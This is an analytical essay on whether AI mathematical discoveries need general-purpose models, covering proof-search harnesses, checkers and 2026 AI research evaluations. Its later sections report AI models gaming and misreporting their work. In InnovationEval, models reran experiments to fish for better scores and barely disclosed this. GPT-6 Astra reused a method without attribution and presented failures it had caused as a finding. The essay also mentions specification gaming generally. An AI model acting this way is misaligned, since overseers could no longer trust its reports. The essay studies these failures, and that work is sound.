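The study also tested how much the language model mattered. On a fairly simple problem about an inequality, a model costing about a thirtieth as much per output token needed roughly twice as many calls, but it still beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small models to discover new solutions to a well-known problem about sets of points with no three in a line, and gained nothing from larger ones. For the easier problems, then, the model may need to do little more than write sensible variations on a program,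 and a model trained only on code might be good enough.

### AlphaProof Nexus

AlphaProof Nexus searches for proofs, starting from a Lean file with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, Lean reports any errors, and Gemini tries again. In the full version, ten copies of this process share a collection of partial proofs. A cheaper Gemini model ranks the partial proofs by how promising they look, and AlphaProof tries to fill the remaining gaps.

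*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* reports that the full version resolved 9 of 353 statements about Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, however, the nine statements belong to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

One of the nine, from Problem 12, shows the kind of idea involved. Erdős and András Sárközy asked in 1970 about infinite sets of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. Can such a set always contain at least some fixed multiple of $\sqrt{N}$ numbers up to *N*? The agent built one from widely separated blocks:

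1. All the numbers in a block lie between some *P* and 1.1*P*. If *a*, *b* and *c* are in the same block and *a* divides *b* + *c*, the quotient must be 2, because *b* + *c* is between 2*P* and 2.2*P*. So *a* is exactly halfway between *b* and *c*.
2. The agent ruled this out by basing each block on numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, such as 0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and 10. No three of these are evenly spaced.
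3. Each block also has its own odd prime, which divides every number in that block and leaves remainder 1 in every later one. If *a* is in the block and at least one of *b* and *c* is in a later block, their sum leaves remainder 1 or 2. The prime therefore doesn't divide the sum, and neither does *a*.

The proof is a good example of recombining known methods to answer a question that several people had worked on. After it appeared, somebody noticed that a small change to the construction in the 1970 paper would also have worked.

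AlphaProof Nexus also proved a conjecture about graphs posed in 1996 by Graffiti, a narrow program built to generate conjectures.

Afterwards, the researchers ran simpler systems on the nine Erdős statements that the full version had solved.

| System | Statements solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with feedback from Lean | 9 |
| The same loop with either of two smaller Gemini models | 0 |
| One of the smaller models with AlphaProof as a tool | 0 |
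| AlphaProof alone | 0 |

The full version was two to five times cheaper than the basic Gemini loop on two of the harder problems, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. The researchers had expected the elaborate design to matter more because, when they planned the study, simple loops had done poorly on competition problems.

The comparison between AlphaProof and Gemini is the closest thing here to a direct test of a specialised model against a general-purpose one, and Gemini won easily. But the test favoured Gemini in several ways. A system led by Gemini had already solved all nine statements. The basic loop had 100 attempts at each, while AlphaProof had about 64 hours on one of Google's chips, worth roughly $140 at the paper's prices. AlphaProof also ran without the practice on variations of a problem that had helped it at the olympiad. The smaller Gemini models also failed,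 although they too are general-purpose, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's advantage may have come from its size or its mathematical training, with its knowledge of other subjects contributing little.

### What is specialised in these systems

AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof Nexus are specialised in their harnesses, but general-purpose models propose most of their ideas. This makes them very different from EQP.

| System | What proposes ideas | What judges them |
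|---|---|---|
| EQP | Fixed rules for combining equations | The same rules |
| PatternBoost | A network trained on constructions for one problem | A scoring program |
| AlphaProof | A network trained to prove statements in Lean | Lean |
| AlphaEvolve | General-purpose language models | A scoring program |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Gemini, with AlphaProof filling gaps | Lean and a ranking model |

The same applies to Aristotle and Seed-Prover, the formal systems from the 2025 olympiad, to the extent that they rely on broadly trained language models. A discovery by such a system therefore doesn't refute the weaker form of the necessity claim. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because either the model or the harness could have caused it.

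### Changing the harness and keeping the model

Researchers can learn what a harness contributes by running one model in several harnesses. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) did this with the 492 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus had attempted.

Adamczewski's basic agent had little more than a command line, a text editor, Lean and some mathematical software. Using Claude Opus 4.8, with a limit of $50 per conjecture, it resolved 147 conjectures, or 30%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus. The cost was similar, at about $10 per conjecture resolved. Adamczewski relates this to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with plenty of computing power tend to beat methods with human knowledge built in. But Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the Gemini model inside AlphaProof Nexus, so the better score may be due to the newer model.

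A second experiment avoids this problem. Adamczewski chose 100 of the conjectures at random, raised the limit to $200, and ran three models, each in three harnesses. The first harness was the basic agent, the second added the offline library of papers that *FrontierMath Erdős* also used, and the third added helper agents, permanent memory and a to-do list. Neither addition improved the results. With only 100 conjectures, each score has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

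These conjectures are mostly obscure. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. One conjecture was that 43 is the largest number that has at most two different digits in every base from 3 up to one less than itself. In base 5, for example, 43 is 133. A model proved this for about $5 by showing that every number from 289 upwards has three different digits in one of four bases near its square root. One of the listed successes seems to be trivial, because the Lean version defined a second sequence as a copy of the first, and the task was to determine whether they matched.

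Liu reports the opposite finding for three harnesses that he and his collaborators developed. The simplest, Rethlas, alternates between writing and checking a proof. In Danus, a lead agent divides the problem among several Rethlas-style workers, who add each verified fact to a shared network. Pharos, a version of Danus for stronger models, gives workers longer tasks and records which routes they have tried.

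| Problem | Model alone | Model in a harness |
|---|---|---|
| Are all roots of certain polynomials real? | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra didn't finish | Rethlas found a counterexample in 5 hours |
| Construct an analogue of a geometric object for matroids | GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress | Danus succeeded in about 5 days |
| Find an algebraic proof of a known theorem in geometry | GPT-6 Astra Pro failed, even with expert guidance | Pharos succeeded in 20 hours |

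Matroids are structures that generalise the idea of independence among vectors. Danus verified 3,157 facts about the matroid problem, of which the proof needed 499. Rethlas had failed on the same problem in all three attempts, even though it, like Danus's workers, used a GPT-5.5 model.

These are selected cases, and Liu doesn't claim otherwise. He learned of the matroid problem from a mathematician who had just solved it and had found that GPT-5.5 Pro couldn't. Since the problem was chosen partly because the model failed at it, a harness could not do worse than the model. The harnesses also used far more computation than a chat session, and Danus used a Claude model as its leader.

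### Why the two findings differ

Adamczewski and Liu may both be right, because they started from different baselines. The basic agent in *OEIS Open* already worked in a loop in which it could test a proof in Lean, read the errors and continue until its budget ran out. Liu compared his harnesses with models in a web interface, which had no separate checker. Adamczewski's agent therefore started with much of what Rethlas added.

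*CAM-Bench* (2026), a set of problems in applied mathematics, also suggests that a basic loop makes a large difference. GPT-5.4 completed 44% of its Lean files when it could repair its own errors. The best model without such a loop completed about 20%, even with 32 attempts at each file. The models without a loop gave correct informal answers at least 70% of the time, so they could often do the mathematics but couldn't write it in Lean. Because the models were different, we can't attribute the whole gap to the loop.

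Task length probably matters too. Liu expects models to still need some kind of harness whenever a task is too long for them to keep all their work in view. A five-day project with thousands of intermediate facts fits that description much better than an obscure conjecture about digits. The AlphaProof Nexus results follow the same pattern, since the system's elaborate version saved money mainly on hard problems.

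Spending is another possible explanation. Adamczewski gave each harness the same budget and found that the share of conjectures resolved rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Liu's harnesses had no such limit. Some of their advantage may come from more computation, although a good harness also lets a model use five days productively. A fair test would give Danus and a basic loop equal budgets on the same long problems, chosen before either had been tried on them.

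### High-rank elliptic curves

A general-purpose model can also discover something by running a specialised search, as happened with elliptic curves in 2026. These are curves such as

$$y^2 = x^3 - 2$$

and mathematicians want to know which of their points have coordinates that are whole numbers or fractions. One such point here is (3, 5). If we draw the tangent at that point, it meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), and further lines give as many more points as we like. The *rank* of a curve is the number of independent starting points that we need to generate all the others in this way, apart from a finite number of exceptions. This curve has rank 1. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large.

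Elliptic curves of high rank are extremely hard to find. In 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank 29, beating a record of 28 that had stood since 2006 (Diehl, *New Rank 29 Elliptic Curve*). In 2026, Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. Bischoff writes in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that breaking the record took only days.

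The AI-assisted searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. It starts from a family of curves that all have many independent points, then looks for members of the family with even more. The new curves are real discoveries, and a computer can check that the listed points are independent. But a human idea guided the search, so they aren't autonomous results. They also provide little evidence that the search needed a general-purpose model, because narrow software can do the searching once someone has a good technique, as it did for the earlier records. A general-purpose model may still be useful for writing and improving that software.

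### The missing comparison

To isolate the effect of breadth, developers would need to train two models of the same size with equal computing power, one on mathematics alone and the other on text of every kind. They would then give both models the same reinforcement learning, harness and open problems. If the mathematics-only model did as well as the other, breadth would be unnecessary for problems of that kind. If it did much worse in repeated trials, that would be the first good evidence for the weaker form of the necessity claim.

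No one appears to have published such an experiment with models as strong as those of 2026. Liu says that training a model with leading mathematical ability is too expensive for most research groups, which is one reason they work on harnesses instead. The companies that can afford it have commercial reasons to build general models. It would also be hard to decide what counts as mathematics alone, because mathematical papers are written in human languages and many draw on physics or computer science. There is far less mathematical text than general text, so the specialised model would have to be trained repeatedly on the same material or on artificial problems.

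Each of the closest available comparisons has an important gap. Jiang and colleagues describe two models, LLEMMA and DeepSeekMath, whose developers reported better scores after extra training on mathematical material. But this training was added to existing models, so it shows the value of adding mathematics, not the effect of removing everything else. AlphaGeometry's language model, which learned only from artificial geometry proofs, was a better guide to olympiad geometry than GPT-4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than AlphaProof on the nine Erdős statements. The two models in each of these comparisons differed in size, training method and computing budget.

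A smaller version of the experiment might be affordable. Even Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, resolved 22% of the conjectures in *OEIS Open*, and models resolved many of the conjectures for less than $10 each. Two modest models, one trained only on mathematics, might therefore resolve enough conjectures for a meaningful comparison, though the result might not hold for harder problems.

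## Whether machine-checkable proof makes mathematics a special case

Someone can accept that AI has made real discoveries in mathematics and still believe that discovery in other subjects needs general intelligence. A computer can check a proof, so a machine can perhaps succeed in mathematics by trying a great many ideas and keeping whichever one passes. A biologist has no such test for a new theory. If this is right, the proofs of 2026 refute the necessity claim for mathematics but are little evidence about the rest of science.

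### Reward, filter and certificate

AI developers and mathematicians use checkers at different points in the work:

- as a *reward* during training, when the score for each attempt determines how the model's parameters change
- as a *filter* during search, when a system produces many candidate proofs or steps and keeps those that pass
- as a *certificate* afterwards, when somebody has a finished proof and wants other people to believe it

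AlphaProof used Lean as both a reward and a filter. The Riemann proof relied on Lean for verification because the written version was too long for anyone to read.

A check used as a training reward has to be quick, because a training run uses it a huge number of times. It also has to be hard to cheat, because training reinforces any trick that earns a high score. A check used as a certificate can be slow, since people only need to run it a few times, but it must convince those who distrust the author. When a check is used as a filter, how accurate it has to be depends on how good the candidates are.

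### How accurate a filter has to be

Suppose a system writes 1,000 candidate proofs and exactly one is correct. A checker that accepts every correct proof, but also 5% of the wrong ones, will pass the correct proof along with about 50 false ones:

$$999 \times 0.05 \approx 50$$

A proof picked at random from those the imperfect checker accepted has only a 2% chance of being the correct one. A perfect checker would accept only the correct proof. The system could then write a million bad proofs for every good one and waste only computing time.

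More generally, if a share *p* of the candidates is correct and the checker wrongly accepts a share $\varepsilon$ of the rest, then the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon$ fixed at 5%, the result depends heavily on the quality of the candidates:

| Correct proofs per 1,000 candidates | False proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
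|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 500 | 25 | 95% |

A weak model needs a nearly perfect verifier, but a mediocre one can be enough for a strong model. In the Gemini study of 700 Erdős problems, for example, the system's own verifier accepted 137 fundamentally flawed answers among the 200 that were graded.

One remedy is to check each candidate several times. If three independent checks each wrongly accept 5% of false proofs, the expected number of surviving false proofs falls from 50 after one check to about 0.12 after all three. But if each check also rejects a correct proof 20% of the time, the correct proof has only a 51% chance of surviving.

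Checks by similar models are also rarely independent. Liu describes a number theory proof that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed for twelve rounds without finding an error. The harness OSVerify then found one, even though it was running the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's kernel doesn't have this problem, because it applies fixed rules regardless of how plausible an argument seems.

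### Marcus and Yudkowsky

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that mathematics suits AI unusually well. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that it has much bearing on anything else. He points out that Alpöge and Claude depended on Lean, which is special-purpose software, and on Mathlib, more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds if not thousands of people wrote over several years. Medicine has nothing comparable, and he presumes that Mathlib is of little use for open-ended problems in biology, business or robotics. We can set out the argument as follows:

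1. Mathematics has a cheap and nearly perfect checker.
2. With such a checker, search can take the place of judgement.
3. Other sciences have no such checker.
4. Success in mathematics therefore tells us little about discovery in other sciences.

Marcus compares the Riemann proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He calls that victory an amazing use of brute force for a special purpose, which didn't generalise to much else. He adds that general intelligence can't have arrived, since Alpöge still had to guide the work.

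Marcus had been less definite in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's new system could be a legitimate step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with no generality. He said OpenAI had disclosed too little about the system's architecture, training and failures for outsiders to tell which.

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which Yudkowsky thinks unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

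Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that having a test makes a large difference. They disagree mainly about how many fields have one. Marcus has in mind medicine and business, where tests are slow or ambiguous, while Yudkowsky is thinking of AI research, where many experiments produce a numerical result.

The comparison with Deep Blue fits Lean and Mathlib, which are only for mathematics. It fits Claude less well, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people also use Claude to write software and answer questions on almost any subject. EQP, the program that solved the Robbins problem, would be a closer match to Deep Blue. Marcus also wrote, two days after the announcement, that he hadn't heard of any new technique from the proof. A week later, Axiom Math extended the proof's method to a large class of number fields.

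### What checking costs and what it leaves out

Lean's kernel is very reliable, as the premise about a near-perfect checker requires. Even if the kernel still has bugs, a false proof would also have to pass any other checkers people chose to run, and Breitner says 36 are now available.

Writing the formal proof has taken the larger effort. Liu mentions the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a whole team formalised one difficult theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. By August 2026 a team of Claude agents could write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with one line of mathematics from people. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that in November Anthropic said its new model Fable 5.2 had built one in 30 hours.

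That is nearly nine times as fast, though elapsed time is a poor guide to the amount of computing, and the later run came after Anthropic had published a complete formal proof. Either way, the ease of checking proofs comes partly from mathematics itself, but general-purpose models are responsible for much of it. They might also make checking easier in other fields, for instance by writing thorough tests for software, but they can't reduce a five-year clinical trial to a few hours.

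Even in mathematics, the kernel checks only proofs, and people still have to confirm that the formal definitions are the right ones. This matters most when the ideas come from outside mathematics. In November OpenAI had a computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, but physicists still needed to look at the formal version. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that the physicists OpenAI appointed affirmed the formal version, but that the 1,147-page written proof had not been released.

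No proof checker can test whether a question is worth asking. Lean accepts any correctly proved theorem, whether it is important or pointless. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *the month ai conquered math*, wrote that the company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics". Within a proof, Lean's kernel can confirm that a lemma is correct but not that it will help, and Daniel Litt thinks finding the right lemmas is often harder than proving them.

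The special-case argument therefore applies only to the stage of research that has a checker. If AI systems have succeeded mostly at that stage, that somewhat supports Marcus, but they also had to choose lemmas and strategies without a checker.

### Whether search replaced judgement

Computers could check formal proofs long before AI could find important ones. Natarajan Shankar completed a machine-checked proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in 1986, and Lean dates from the 2010s. If a perfect checker and a fast search were enough, somebody could have settled the Riemann hypothesis years ago. As the calculations about listing every proof showed, such a search is hopeless without a good guide. In 2026, the candidate proofs improved far more than the checkers did.

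Several leading results also began as proofs in ordinary language. General-purpose models reached gold standard at the 2025 olympiad without Lean, and OpenAI's model wrote its unit-distance proof in prose that mathematicians could read and check. Liu gives another example, a 108-page manuscript that an internal version of Claude produced in August under Alpöge's direction. It answers a question that Heinz Hopf asked in 1947, whether the six-dimensional sphere can have a *complex structure*, which is roughly a consistent way of doing calculus with complex numbers on it. Boris Alexeev formalised the proof only after Alpöge had posted the manuscript. In these cases a formal checker was used, if at all, to confirm a finished proof rather than to screen out faulty attempts.

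Even so, the models may have learned to write such proofs with the help of a checker. The companies don't publish enough about training for outsiders to measure how much this mattered. The results therefore show that the models didn't need to search with a perfect filter when they made the discoveries, but not that AI would have become good at mathematics without automatic checking during training.

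*HorizonMath*, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems, is a more direct test of what automatic checking can achieve. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) chose problems whose answers are hard to find but easy for a program to check. Some require an object, such as a Hadamard matrix of a size nobody has constructed, and others require an improvement on the best published result. Most require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate, such as a complicated integral whose value begins 1.77425.

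A proposed formula normally has to match the true value to 20 decimal places. If a program tries a million unrelated formulas whose values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, about ten will match 1.77425 to five decimal places by accident, but the chance that any will match the true value to 20 places is about one in $10^{14}$. The check therefore rules out almost all wrong formulas, except those that contain a hidden numerical approximation, though it doesn't prove that the remaining ones are correct. Wang and colleagues use another language model to look for hidden approximations.

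Most leading models scored below 10%. Wang and colleagues identified six new results, three from GPT-5.4 Pro and three from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problems aren't beyond current models. But most remain unsolved even though they have a fast checker, which is hard to explain if checking accounts for most of AI's success in mathematics. Longer searches that use the checker might well raise the scores, although the problems were meant to resist standard search methods.

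A task outside mathematics supports the same conclusion. In the CIFAR speedrun, competitors try to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible, and an automatic test scores each entry. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings. For example, every run by either model shortened the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable introduced new ideas. The scoring method was the same for all three models, so the difference must have come from the models or the software around them.

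Search and judgement therefore aren't really alternatives. With a checker, a system can try bad ideas without accepting a false proof, but a person or a program still has to come up with a good idea.

### Tests outside mathematics

Some fields outside mathematics also have good checkers. Programmers run automatic tests on their software, and engineers can time an algorithm. Biologists can make a protein and measure whether it attaches to its target. Liu expects techniques from research mathematics to transfer to long tasks in software engineering, theoretical physics and writing fast code for AI chips. He thinks mathematics is useful practice partly because correctness is objective in principle and there is no noise from the physical world.

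Proteins are a good example of a slower check. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports OpenAI's finding that 35 of 322 proteins (about 11%) shaped by its model GPT-6.2 attached to their targets. That success rate is near the third row of the table above, and it means a laboratory doesn't need a perfect checker or a million attempts. But attaching to a target is only the first requirement for a useful drug, and the later ones take much longer to test.

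Tests in other fields, even quick ones, are usually weaker than proofs. Running a sorting algorithm on a thousand lists checks only those lists, while a proof that it sorts correctly covers every list. Scores may also be noisy. If a researcher trains the same AI model ten times with different random choices and reports only the best run, a worthless method will look better than it is by about one and a half standard deviations. The CIFAR post reduced this noise by running each solution 200 times. A model tasked with raising a score can exploit these weaknesses, a behavior called *specification gaming*.

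A numerical score doesn't guarantee rapid progress either. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR looked for signs that AI was speeding up discovery. Its note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports an apparently clear acceleration in solutions to Erdős problems, though the historical baseline is unreliable. METR found no clear acceleration on seven optimisation problems, including text compression, the chess program Stockfish and the speed of training small AI models. People had been improving those scores for years, so the easy gains may already have been made.

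The evidence that best supports Yudkowsky comes from AI research. METR examined Anthropic and reported in November that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on that project, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already passed the threshold that its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration.

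METR measured this progress mainly with benchmarks, which are tests scored automatically or nearly so. The progress is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up work towards testable goals, as Yudkowsky predicted, but it doesn't establish that AI can direct the work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, AI systems in some projects now propose and test their own ideas, but people still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

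### The same models on research work

Several studies in 2026 tested how well AI does when nobody directs it. They used models from about the same period as the famous proofs, on tasks that ranged from those with a clear score to those only an expert could judge.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet.

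On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training a lot. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure was 15%. The method also seemed to copy earlier ones. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check everything the models claimed, which removes much of the benefit.

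Newer models that had apparently memorised the SDPO paper still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without saying where it came from. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad experiments. So finding the right idea wasn't the models' only difficulty.

**Unpublished research questions.** In July, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which tested leading AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the agents had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and a machine of their own. The original researchers judged the resulting papers as they would a submission and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the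 engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They misjudged what was worth publishing, didn't retreat properly from bad approaches, managed their resources poorly and drifted from their instructions. They also responded without much imagination when an experiment turned out to have a flawed design.

Epoch AI also tested six models on eleven tasks that its staff do regularly, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against the standard for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. None of the work would have been acceptable without revision.

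The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about those models.

In November Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that again none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in any system that has to check its own work.

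The most favourable result appeared in October in Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, which separated choosing experiments from running them. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

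TasteVal seems to contradict the other studies, but it tested a narrower task. Opus 5.5 had to choose the next experiment well, but didn't have to manage a whole project, write honest code or decide whether a result deserved a paper. It was also a newer model than those in InnovationEval. If both findings hold up, AI's research judgement may be better than its ability to complete a project by itself. That would count against the view that AI succeeds only where a checker can replace judgement.

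METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared how much two AI models help human researchers. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. The task had a clear score and a person in charge, and Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis had roughly the same setup.

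### Checkability, training data and task length

These studies seem to show that AI does well where a program can check the work and badly elsewhere. The pattern within Epoch AI's tasks and the rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues both fit this reading. InnovationEval fits it less well, because the models had a numerical score to improve and still made little progress.

A supporter of Marcus could reply that the score in InnovationEval was too slow and noisy to count as a good checker. If each serious experiment took 30 of the 3,000 hours, a model could test only 100 ideas, whereas AlphaEvolve's programs could try millions of candidates within minutes. This is a fair reply, but it changes the criterion from whether a field has a test to how many attempts a researcher can make and how good each one is. Models need fewer attempts as they improve.

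Training data, rather than ease of checking, may explain AI's success in mathematics. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares two models in fields that both have automatic tests. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Ease of checking can't explain why one model leads in mathematics and the other in software. Differences in training probably explain it, though Lee's figures don't show what those differences were, and the gap in software is small.

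Training data is also hard to separate from checking, because a checker can help generate data. AlphaProof practised on about a million translated problems and learned from every proof that Lean accepted. Nobody can produce a million correctly graded research projects in biology that way. Part of mathematics' current advantage may therefore come from checking during training.

Task length matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation. Claude's work on the zeros of the zeta function took a day and a half, OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, and Danus needed about five days for its matroid problem. Those projects were comparable in length to the six days agents spent on failed AI research. We also lack a good measure of the longest task current models can manage. R&D World reports that METR put the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol at 71 hours of human work, with a range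 from 13 to 11,400 hours, and didn't consider the estimate robust.

Checking and length affect each other. If a project has 500 steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$$

If a checker catches each mistake as it happens and the model can try again, a longer project mainly takes more time. In mathematics, a researcher can divide the work into lemmas and check each one before relying on it. In most other research, a bad early decision may go unnoticed until the end, as with GPT-6 Astra's token limit. Catching mistakes early may be the main benefit of checkable proof, and it would help a careful human team as much as a machine.

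None of these studies varied only one factor, so they can't show how much each factor matters. A better experiment would give the same model the same tasks with and without an automatic checker, holding time and money constant. Researchers could do this in mathematics by taking Lean away, and in AI research by hiding the score until the end.

For now, checkability explains well why AI can work on mathematics for so long without going astray, but explains poorly where the ideas come from. Success in mathematics is therefore reasonable evidence about fields with quick, reliable tests, and weaker evidence about fields where a test takes years or nobody agrees on what would count as one. Discovery in the latter fields may still need general intelligence, but AI's failures there can't establish that, because the models may have lacked suitable training or feedback.

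### Discovery without general competence

Epoch AI's work test also measures how a model that has resolved open mathematical problems performs at other jobs, a comparison that was missing for the famous proofs. GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 Erdős conjectures that Thomas Bloom had chosen for their difficulty and interest. The following month it fell short of the employee standard on all eleven of Epoch AI's tasks, most of which are routine for the people who do them.

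The five solutions are the most direct evidence so far against the strong form of the necessity claim, that discovery needs general competence. All five were autonomous, and given the standard Bloom set for his conjectures, it is hard to deny that they are discoveries.

The measurement is limited because eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample of intellectual work, and because Epoch AI made the test harder by removing a simple charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do. Still, a model that mistakes its own faulty settings for a scientific finding is unlikely to reach a skilled human level in most other occupations, so a defender of the strong form would have difficulty showing that GPT-6 Astra does. The evidence is consistent with the weaker form, that discovery needs a general-purpose model, because GPT-6 Astra is one.
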